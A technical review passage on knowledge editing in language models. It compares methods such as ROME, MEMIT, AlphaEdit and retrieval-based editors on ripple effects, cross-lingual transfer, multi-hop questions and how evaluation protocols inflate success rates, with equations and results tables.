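StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues derived from this theory, makes two changes to UltraEdit. It starts with a small set of warm-up edits so that the statistics are usable when the main series begins, and it normalizes with the full covariance matrix, which also removes correlations between components. In Mistral, dropping the warm-up reduced efficacy from 78.9% to 77.0%, and dropping the full covariance reduced it to 75.1%. Warm-up edits using medical facts worked about as well, so the warm-up edits don't need to resemble the later ones. After 500,000 edits in Llama-3, StableEdit reached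 72.4% efficacy and 66.9% generalization, compared with 69.0% and 63.6% for UltraEdit. Ma and colleagues tracked Llama-3's general language ability for up to 30,000 edits and found it largely unchanged.

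## What else changes, and what should change but does not

An edited model can pass CounterFact's tests and still give inconsistent answers. The tests cover paraphrases of the edited fact and similar facts about other subjects, but not the new fact's implications or other facts about the same subject. Edits often fail to change many answers that should follow from the new fact, and they often change answers about the subject that the edit should not affect.

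### Reversed statements

After an edit that makes Tim Cook the CEO of Microsoft, a model may complete "Tim Cook is CEO of" with "Microsoft" and "The CEO of Apple is" with "Tim Cook". ROME and MEMIT calculate the change from the key at the last subject token, which here is "Cook". The second prompt doesn't contain his name, so the edited layer receives the key for "Apple" instead. The share of the edit that reaches another key $k$ is the fraction from ROME's derivation:

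$$\alpha = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Keys of different subjects usually have little in common. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.04 between them in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. If the keys have equal length and the covariance $C$ is left out, $\alpha$ equals the cosine, so about 4% of an edit would reach an unrelated subject.

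A larger overlap wouldn't solve the problem. The edit adds a vector that pushes the model towards "Microsoft", but the answer to the reversed question is a person's name. Changing that answer requires a second edit with its own key and value. The first request doesn't specify who now runs Apple.

### The same fact in another language

Translating a prompt keeps the fact's direction, from subject to object, but changes the tokens of the subject's name and often its script. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* tests how well edits made in English carry over to other languages in Llama-3.1 8B. After AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, the new object was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu. The test compares only two answers, so random choice would score about 50%,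 and the last three figures are weak evidence that anything transferred.

Suppose $r_1$ is the correction that the edit adds for the English key, and $r_2$ is the correction that the same fact would need in Hindi. The Hindi key receives $\alpha r_1$, so the part still missing is $r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Splitting $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part $r_2^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}$, gives

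$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

The first term shrinks if the keys overlap by the right amount. The second remains however much they overlap, because an English edit only adds multiples of $r_1$. With ROME edits at layer 20, the part at right angles to $r_1$ was 0.88 to 0.97 times as long as $r_1$ in all four languages. When the best layer was chosen separately for each fact, the ratio was still 0.77 to 0.80.

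The researchers then fine-tuned the model to produce similar hidden states for the same fact in different languages. The table shows ROME's results before and after this fine-tuning.

| Language | $\alpha$ before | $\alpha$ after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
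| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

Far more of the edit now reached the other languages, but efficacy rose in only two of them and fell in German, so similar keys are evidently not enough to make an edit work across languages. ROME is a poor method for testing this, though, since its efficacy in this set-up was only 50.8% in English. The alignment also lowered scores on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

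The geometry also predicts behaviour only loosely. The size of the gap had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.22 with the loss from editing in English instead of the target language. The part at right angles was as large for German as for Hindi, yet AlphaEdit's edits carried over well to German. This is probably because many different vectors can produce the same answer, and $r_2$ is only the one the search happened to find.

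### Facts that follow from an edit

Other consequences of an edit stay within one language but involve a different relation or person. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and built a test set for them, RippleEdits. It contains 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata and 2,000 false ones, half of them about popular subjects. (The abstract gives a total of 5,000, but the subsets add up to 4,000.) Hand-written rules for 54 relations generate about 19 to 27 questions for each edit.

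One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2 XL on four kinds of question, averaged over the three subsets.

| Kind of question | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
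| Composition with a fact about another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the edit applied to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", and whether the edited model still named Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister. The edits carried over to other names at least 86.8% of the time in every setting. Averaged over all six kinds of question, editing methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model.

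These scores are worse than they look, because Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. For relation specificity, which tests other facts about the subject that shouldn't change, the score before editing was therefore 100%. After editing with ROME, the model answered only just over a third of those questions correctly.

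Wrong answers after an edit seldom repeated the old answer. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after ROME edits, the model gave the original object in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. So even when an edit fails to produce an expected consequence, it usually changes the model's output.

Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On logical generalization, ROME scored 53.8% in GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject affects more facts. In Wikidata, the popular subjects averaged 115 facts each and the random ones 13.

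Putting the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. With the fact in the prompt, these models could therefore infer many consequences that they missed after ROME wrote it into a weight matrix.

Comparisons between methods on this test need care, because each method is scored only on the edits it gets right. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could therefore appear to handle ripple effects well. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, between 18 and 99 of the same 100 edits qualified for scoring, depending on the model and method.

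### Questions that chain several facts

The two composition tests in RippleEdits require the model to combine two facts. At about the same time, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested chains of two to four facts. They took chains from Wikidata, kept those whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and changed one or more links. In one example, the creator of the film *WALL-E* changes from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, moves to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Stanton's employer Pixar is based, to Beijing.

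ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a question counts as correct if the model answers at least one version correctly. The table shows results for GPT-J on 3,000 questions, with the edits for each question made separately. The last column shows results when the model is prompted to write out its reasoning (chain of thought).

| Method | New facts recalled | All links recalled | Chained question | With reasoning |
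|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for 91.3% of the questions, but it answered only 7.0% of them. GPT-J was already poor at combining facts, answering 40.5% before editing, but the edited model answered only about a sixth as many.

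The way these edits work helps explain the failure. The question about *WALL-E* contains the subject of the first edit but not the words "University of Glasgow", so reading the question does not produce the key for the second edit. The model would have to work out Watt's employer and produce something close to that key before the edited layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, probably too early for the model to have completed the first steps. If the model writes out its reasoning, the university's name appears in the text and the second edit can take effect, which fits ROME's rise from 7.4% to 19.9%.

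MQuAKE also includes 1,868 questions about real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the move from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact, but models edited with either method answered only 0.3% of the chained questions. With reasoning, the score rose to 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT, compared with 38.2% for MEND. Zhong and colleagues could only guess why MEND did so much better.

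The same paper proposes MeLLo, a method that keeps the edits in an external list. The model splits the question into parts, answers each one, and checks each answer against the closest entry in the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts when the list held the edits for one question, and 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000. MEMIT with reasoning answered 11.8% with the edits for one question and 5.4% with the edits for all 3,000.

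In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected this set of 3,000 because some edits contradicted facts that other questions relied on. For example, one question's edit might move the University of Glasgow to Beijing while another question relied on its being in Glasgow. Such conflicts matter only when a test inserts the edits for many questions together, so they don't affect the comparison in the table.

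### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models often write out intermediate steps without being asked. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps old editing methods. They inserted false facts into four chat models with up to 9 billion parameters, asked chained questions as an ordinary user would, and had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 5. ROME's average factuality grade, rescaled to 100, was 55.0 in Llama-3.1, 64.6 in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 65.8 in Qwen3.5. The unedited Llama and Mistral models scored 3.4 and 5.0, so the edits must account for nearly all of the edited models' grades.

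Qwen3.5's answers received an average grade of 65.8, with 56.7% receiving full marks and 24.2% receiving none. Ye and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model either uses the new fact and completes the chain or doesn't use the fact at all. Among the correct answers, 81.3% worked through the chain in order, compared with 75% before editing.

Models with greater general ability also did better. MEMIT's score rose from 47 in a half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to 60 in Qwen3.5. The comparison covers only four models, which differ in much besides their ability to reason, so it can't establish the cause.

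These results are consistent with MQuAKE's, because ROME and MEMIT still failed when the models had to answer a chained question directly, which is how earlier studies tested them. Step-by-step reasoning breaks the question into parts, so the edit has to change only one of them. Such reasoning would be less useful for a reversed question. The edit has no effect until the model writes "Tim Cook", and nothing in "The CEO of Microsoft is" leads it to write that name.

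### Other facts about the same subject

When the subject's name does appear, the edit takes effect even if the question is about a different relation, because the key can't depend on words after the name. Ye and colleagues measured how often an edit made the new object more probable than the correct answer to a different question. The figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model and method | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation |
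|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion), no edit | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 |
| Mistral (7 billion), no edit | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| ROME | 50.9 | 19.4 |
| MEMIT | 70.3 | 21.2 |

CounterFact's specificity test belongs in the right-hand column, where the damage is small. It misses the much larger effect in the left-hand column, which is consistent with the low scores for relation specificity in RippleEdits. To a considerable extent, MEMIT teaches the model to give the new object whenever the subject appears, rather than only in answer to one question.

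This spillover may also cause some of the failures on chained questions. After MEMIT edits in Llama-3.1, the model wrongly favoured the edit's new object in 43.4% of such questions, up from 6.3% before editing. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the prime minister, the model may answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked who the prime minister's wife is.

Part of the problem comes from how MEMIT searches for its target vectors. It takes large steps, with a learning rate of 0.5, and then shortens any vector that exceeds the cap. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting vectors were still much longer than the model's normal ones. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought them back to a normal length. In Llama-3.1, MEMIT with this one change beat MEMIT-LTI, a version with three extra constraints against such spillover, on every measure. The finding poses a problem for theories about where to edit, because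 changing a routine setting helped more than adding constraints derived from how models recall facts.

### Several edits to one subject

Changing both the CEO and the headquarters of Apple gives MEMIT conflicting targets for one key. Its compromise between them may produce neither answer. MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for a single vector that gives the right answer to both questions. This is possible in principle because attention in later layers can extract different facts from one vector, depending on the question.

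Liu, Si and colleagues found that such joint edits are fragile. They added random noise to the target vector and measured how much noise it took to make the model answer wrongly. In Qwen2.5, the limit averaged 92.9 for a single edit and 23.3 for a joint one. The gradients for two facts about one subject were almost at right angles, so improving one answer did little for the other, and few vectors produced both answers.

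Liu, Si and colleagues then measured how far the edited layer's output moves when someone asks for the fact with a question or an instruction instead of the original statement. The average shift was 26.1, slightly more than a joint edit could tolerate, even though the keys barely changed, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 between wordings. They attribute this to the inverse covariance in MEMIT's formula, which magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Replacing the covariance matrix $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4.

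The comparison suggests failure but doesn't make it certain, contrary to what they claim. Both figures are averages, and the limit comes from random noise. Rewording a prompt shifts the output in a particular direction, which may do more or less harm than noise does.

Their method, RoSE, uses the identity matrix and searches for targets using several wordings of each fact. On S2RKE, a test set with several edits per subject, they asked for the new facts with prompts phrased as instructions. The table gives their results for the unedited models and four methods.

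| Method | Efficacy, Qwen2.5 | Rephrased, Qwen2.5 | Efficacy, Llama-3.1 | Rephrased, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

Most of the gain over MEMIT in Llama-3.1 comes from merging the targets, so the collision was the larger problem there. RoSE did less well when the facts were about people and came from long conversations. Its overall score on those was 21.9 in Qwen2.5 and 24.5 in Llama-3.1, up from 11.3 and 9.4 without editing. RoSE needs all the facts about a subject at once, so it can't add a new one later.

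### Similar subjects

Liu, Si and colleagues go further and call the covariance redundant, since keys of different subjects barely overlap. But we can't infer much about closely related subjects from an average over unrelated ones. As the model reads a basketball player's name, its early layers add information about his sport and country, and much of this is the same for other players. Similar hidden states activate many of the same neurons, which gives similar keys and a higher $\alpha$. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. This would also explain why MEMIT's specificity fell more on CounterFact than on zsRE. CounterFact's control questions concern subjects with the same original object, while zsRE's are unrelated to the edit.

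Small overlaps also add up in mass editing. If each of 10,000 edits affected an unrelated key at 4% of its full strength, and the edits pushed in unrelated directions, their combined effect would be $0.04 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 4$ times that of one full edit. RoSE's specificity stayed within about a point of the unedited models', but its tests concern groups of facts about one subject, so they don't show that a batch of 10,000 edits could omit the covariance.

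### When an edit distorts a structure

The vectors for related subjects can form a shape together, as well as point in similar directions. In Llama models, for example, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a ring in calendar order. Moving one month's vector could therefore disturb what the model has learned about the others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using invented facts whose structure they knew exactly.

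Researchers placed 2,048 entities on a ring in three different random orders. In each order, eight relations linked an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. A two-layer transformer learned these facts from random walks along the links, such as "entity 1, four steps clockwise in order I, entity 4". It recalled 94% to 99% of them. It could also infer the reverse of links it had seen in only one direction, and combine two relations in ways it had not seen. The model's vectors for the entities formed rings.

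To measure damage, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entity vectors before an edit, in a matrix $D_0$, and after it, in a matrix $D$:

$$R = \frac{\|D - D_0\|_F}{\|D_0\|_F}$$

$R$ is 0 if every distance stays the same and 1 if every distance doubles. That doubling would keep the ring's shape, so $R$ measures growth as well as distortion.

Nishi and colleagues used ROME to replace an entity's neighbour with an entity one to four steps away from the correct one. They then tested facts from an order that the edit was supposed to preserve. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points for a change of one step, 66.7 for two, 75.5 for three and 75.4 for four. Average distortion was about 15 times as high for four steps as for one. A single false edit could thus make this small model lose most of the facts it had learned, including facts in orders unrelated to the edit.

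The contradiction between a false fact and the other links in the ring can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because accuracy still fell by about 22 points on average when Nishi and colleagues used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy ($r^2 = 0.905$).

They take this as evidence that damage to the geometry causes the loss, though they don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is also possible. Moving an entity further along the ring probably requires a larger change to the weights, which could harm both the geometry and the answers. Varying the distance while keeping the size of the weight change fixed would help separate the two explanations.

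Nishi and colleagues then tested the idea on the months of the year in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using MEMIT to make 36 false edits in groups of four. For example, one edit might make the model complete "January is followed eight months later by the month of" with "August" instead of "September". In separate runs, the false answers were one, two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because each month is the starting point of three edits with different answers. If the name of the month serves as the subject, these edits also conflict. They saw similar distortion in Mamba, which has a different architecture, and in preliminary tests on countries and their cities.

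### What a correct edit would change

To judge an edit by its consequences, we need to know what those consequences should be. Suppose an edit changes the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. Nishi and colleagues ask whether the model should then deny that Jordan's team, the Chicago Bulls, reached the finals that year, or place Miller on the Bulls. They cite Hase and colleagues, who argued in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024) that such questions are hard to answer in a well-defined way. A person who accepted the new fact could restore consistency by giving up any of several other beliefs.

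RippleEdits has this difficulty in its example for relation specificity, where Prince's mother should stay the same when he gains a new sibling, Carminowe. But under one of the rules for generating questions, siblings have the same mother, so Prince's mother should change to Carminowe's mother. One could instead change Carminowe's mother, or conclude that the two are half-brothers. Each choice is consistent, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one.

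Ye and colleagues describe a similar gap in terms of the algorithm. A request specifies what the model should output after one prompt, and infinitely many models would satisfy it while differing on every other question. The choice of layer, the covariance, the learning rate and anything else that guides the calculation determine which of these models results. Even if everyone agreed on what the consequences of an edit should be, fitting the requested sentence would not guarantee them.

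The problem is most serious for invented facts, which CounterFact and most of the other tests use, because there is no record of what else would be true. MQuAKE's questions about real changes have definite answers. When Rishi Sunak became prime minister, for example, it was a matter of record whom he was married to. GPT-J edited with MEMIT answered 0.3% of these questions correctly.

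## How much success survives realistic testing

Even on the edited question itself, the success rate depends on how the test collects the answer. Standard scores for single edits are often close to 100%, but they are seldom based on answers the model writes out. When researchers test edits that way, the scores fall steeply.

### How a test can supply part of the answer

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Many editing tests use teacher forcing instead. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the test joins the question and the correct answer into one input, and the model predicts all the answer's tokens in a single pass. If the question is $q$ and the correct answer has the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the usual score is the match ratio, the share of tokens that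 the model predicts correctly:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_x P(x \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\big]$$

Suppose the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", and each name is one token. A model that starts with "Walter" gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" much easier to guess. If the model guesses it, it scores 50%, although its own answer would have named the wrong man. Longer answers can hide more errors. If a model predicts each token of a five-token answer correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, its match ratio averages 90%, but it gets the whole answer right only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

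The test also checks the model's output only up to the length of the correct answer, so it can miss errors that come later. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues, gives an example. Asked "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", an edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The correct answer was "April 1st", so the model passes on its first two words even though the full sentence is wrong.

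Teacher forcing would not inflate scores if a test required every token to be right. If a model predicts each token correctly when given the correct earlier ones, it would write the same answer unaided, as long as it always picks the most probable token. The inflation comes from giving partial credit and from ignoring what the model writes after the answer. CounterFact's usual test is lenient in another way, because it only compares the probabilities of two objects, and the model might write neither.

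### The same edits under a stricter protocol

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit to measure the effect of the protocol. It contains 19,249 questions from three existing collections, including real Google searches and trivia questions. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a rephrased version. The edits insert true answers, and the test uses only questions that the model answered wrongly before editing, so answers that were already correct don't count as successful edits.

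The QAEdit study tested six methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, making each edit separately to the original model. Average success on QAEdit was 95.6% under the standard protocol and 38.9% under the stricter one. Harder questions in QAEdit can't explain the drop, because success also fell on the older test sets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

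The stricter protocol makes four changes. It puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write its own answer, lets it continue until it produces a stop token, and uses another language model to check whether the answer is correct. The table combines results, in percentages, from controlled tests on 3,000 QAEdit questions in Llama-3-8B, adding one change per row. FT-M fine-tunes the model on all the tokens of the answer, while GRACE and WISE edit the model without changing its original weights.

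| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, the largest drop in success comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Some models added false or irrelevant statements after the right answer, and others repeated it, as in "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". The judge's instructions count repeated answers as incorrect. That is reasonable if the goal is a usable answer, but repetition doesn't show that the edit failed to insert the fact. ROME and MEMIT search for a vector that makes the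 new object probable, and their objectives don't reward stopping afterwards.

The size of this loss also depends on the prompt. Letting the model generate until it stopped on its own reduced FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2% without the instruction, and from 75.1% to 52.8% with it. Methods also varied widely around the 38.9% average. On QAEdit, GRACE scored below 2% in every model, while ROME scored between 55.5% and 69.1%. On CounterFact, ROME still reached 83.6% to 87.7% under the full stricter protocol, so single ROME edits survive realistic testing fairly well when they replace one short object with another.

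### A thousand edits in sequence

When Yang and colleagues inserted 1,000 QAEdit answers one at a time, FT-M averaged 40.5% success across the three models, while ROME and MEMIT scored at most 0.2%. They report an average of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but the results in their table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3%.

Even under the standard protocol, ROME and MEMIT scored at most 11.4% and 5.8%, respectively, so the models they edited had collapsed by either measure. The choice of protocol matters more for methods that avoid collapse, such as WISE, which scored 80.2% in Llama-2 under the standard protocol and 19.5% under the stricter one.

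Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found a similar gap for AlphaEdit in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. They edited one fact at a time and scored the same edited models with teacher forcing and then with free generation. On MQuAKE, success fell from 91.2% to 60.4% in Llama-3.1 and from 98.6% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Their method, GLIME, fine-tunes on each new fact together with a few earlier ones and general examples of good and bad responses. With free generation, it reached 83.0% in Llama-3.1 and 77.2% in Qwen2.5.

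Teacher forcing alone probably doesn't explain the drop in Qwen2.5. If the answers had at most ten tokens, a match ratio of 98.6% would mean that at most 14% of them contained an error. Some scores also rose with free generation, such as GLIME's on rephrased questions in Qwen2.5, which went from 71.6% to 81.2%. Requiring the exact answer instead of giving partial credit couldn't raise a score, so the two tests must also differ in their prompts or in how they match answers.

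### Training a model to use its edits

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, add a second stage of training after the edits. In the first stage, the model writes out its reasoning for each question, the researchers replace its final answer with the new one, and they fine-tune five MLP layers on the result. To limit the change, they compare each token's probability under the current weights with its probability before the edit:

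$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{before}}(\text{token})}$$

Once $r$ exceeds 1.6, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For example, if a token had a probability of 0.10 before the edit, training stops raising that probability once it passes 0.16.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each edited question, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. Most of the reward is for the correct final answer, and the rest is for format, for leaving out extra material, and for reasoning that agrees with the answer. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average:

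$$A_i = R_i - \frac18\sum_{j=1}^8 R_j$$

A correct final answer is worth 0.7. If two of the eight answers are correct and all eight score the same on everything else, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.525 and the others have an advantage of −0.175.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, then let the models reason and answer freely, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the results. The table gives percentages. The average covers success, generalization and specificity (which they call "locality").

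| Model and test set | Success | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity before editing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), zsRE | 69.4 | 60.8 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 51.5 |
| CounterFact | 59.6 | 43.2 | 29.7 | 36.9 | 44.2 |
| QAEdit | 75.1 | 63.0 | 32.3 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3 (8 billion), zsRE | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 | 38.6 | 55.6 |
| CounterFact | 67.1 | 53.4 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 48.2 |
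| QAEdit | 70.7 | 62.7 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 55.7 |

Editing lowered specificity by 4 to 11 points. The edited models' scores of 24% to 34% are low mainly because the unedited models scored only 28.5% to 44.3%. Other methods did much worse overall. In Qwen2.5, the best of them averaged 12.5 to 21.1, barely above the unedited model. AlphaEdit came closest, with 61.0% success on CounterFact in Llama-3, but it scored zero on the same test in Qwen2.5.

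Nearly all of EtCon's success appears after the second stage. On CounterFact in Llama-3, the first stage alone reached 3.3%, and both stages together reached 67.1%. The second stage also helped other editors on zsRE, raising FT-M from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%, but it raised the unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the first stage stores the fact and the second trains the model to use it.

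The reward formula suggests that the first stage may only need to make the new answer appear now and then, which is a much weaker requirement than storing the fact. An unedited model almost never writes a false answer such as "the United States" for the citizenship of the football manager Fernando Santos. If none of the eight answers matches the edit and they are otherwise equal, every advantage is zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

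When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, one model's reasoning identified Santos as Portuguese, but its answer gave his citizenship as "United States of America". The model then added a correction that he is Portuguese, so the old fact was evidently still available to it after the edit.

The second stage also needs the whole list of edited questions. Its 100 steps would take nearly seven hours at the reported speed of 15 an hour. EtCon's success rate on zsRE in Llama-3 fell from 73.5% after 1,000 edits to 58.2% after 3,000.

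### Half a million changes from Wikidata

A more practical comparison would use facts that people actually needed to update. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers. Some entries are old facts newly added to Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser, rather than changes in the world. But most were new to the five models they tested, which all had 7 to 8 billion parameters and failed on 82% of the questions before any update.

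ROME, its repaired version r-ROME, and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE did not collapse, but its accuracy fell back to its pre-editing level within 10,000 updates.

Retrieval did best. This method stores every question with its answer, finds the two stored questions most similar to the new one, and adds those entries to the prompt. It was almost perfect on the original questions because the store contains them word for word. Reworded questions are a more useful test, and its accuracy was 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on questions rewritten in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Its accuracy on older updates declined as the store filled with similar entries. On questions that combine two facts, retrieval found both facts only 10% of the time, and accuracy stayed near its starting level.

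Thede and colleagues also used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow (rank 4 here), so training adjusts far fewer numbers than $W$ contains. LoRA worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but its accuracy then declined, eventually to the original level or below. Averaging the new adapter with the earlier one after each of the eight periods slowed learning at first, but performance remained stable through the whole series, with very little forgetting.

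The result is strong evidence against using ROME or MEMIT for a long series of separate updates, but weaker evidence against weight editing as a whole, because Thede and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning also had ten passes over each period's facts, a kind of training it hadn't received in earlier comparisons.

### Editors that leave the weights alone

Retrieval is one of several ways to correct a model's answers without changing its original weights. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes two others, SERAC and GRACE. In SERAC, a classifier checks whether a question matches a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using that edit, and otherwise the original model answers. GRACE stores replacement vectors for a layer and uses one when the current hidden state matches its key. WISE keeps a second set of weights for edited facts, and a router sends each question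 to either that set or the original.

LightEdit, which Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) introduced in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, stores facts as text. A retriever finds facts that may be relevant to a question, and a smaller language model discards the irrelevant ones. LightEdit adds the rest to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, so that a new answer, such as the University of Michigan, can more easily replace an old one, such as the Illinois Institute of Technology. On zsRE, LightEdit scored 95.4% for success and 94.8% for rephrased questions, compared with 91.4% and 57.3% for AlphaEdit.

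LightEdit's specificity was 99.7%, largely because of its design. Specificity measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same after editing, and LightEdit uses the unedited model whenever it finds no relevant fact. Even perfect specificity can mean little, since GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged in the sequential QAEdit test but got at most 2.2% of the edited questions right.

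These systems also need more storage as edits accumulate, and most need extra computation for each question. Thede and colleagues found that, after all 506,035 updates, retrieval at most doubled the time to answer. SERAC needs two trained components besides the original model, and LightEdit needs a trained selector, though 1,000 examples were enough to train it.

The success of editing methods that leave the original weights unchanged provides no evidence of where the model stores its facts. If retrieval adds "Michael Jordan plays baseball" to a prompt, the model may answer "baseball" whether it stores the fact that he played basketball in layer 5, layer 20, or both.

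### Why the large numbers and the small ones differ

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, MEMIT's success rate varies widely with the test conditions, even with the same model and questions. In Llama-3, a single edit succeeded 96.7% of the time under the standard protocol and 64.9% under the stricter one. Under the stricter protocol, success was below 30% after 1,000 edits made in one batch, and zero after 1,000 edits made one at a time. The original figure of 98.9% for 10,000 facts came from a single batch in GPT-J, scored by CounterFact's more lenient rule.

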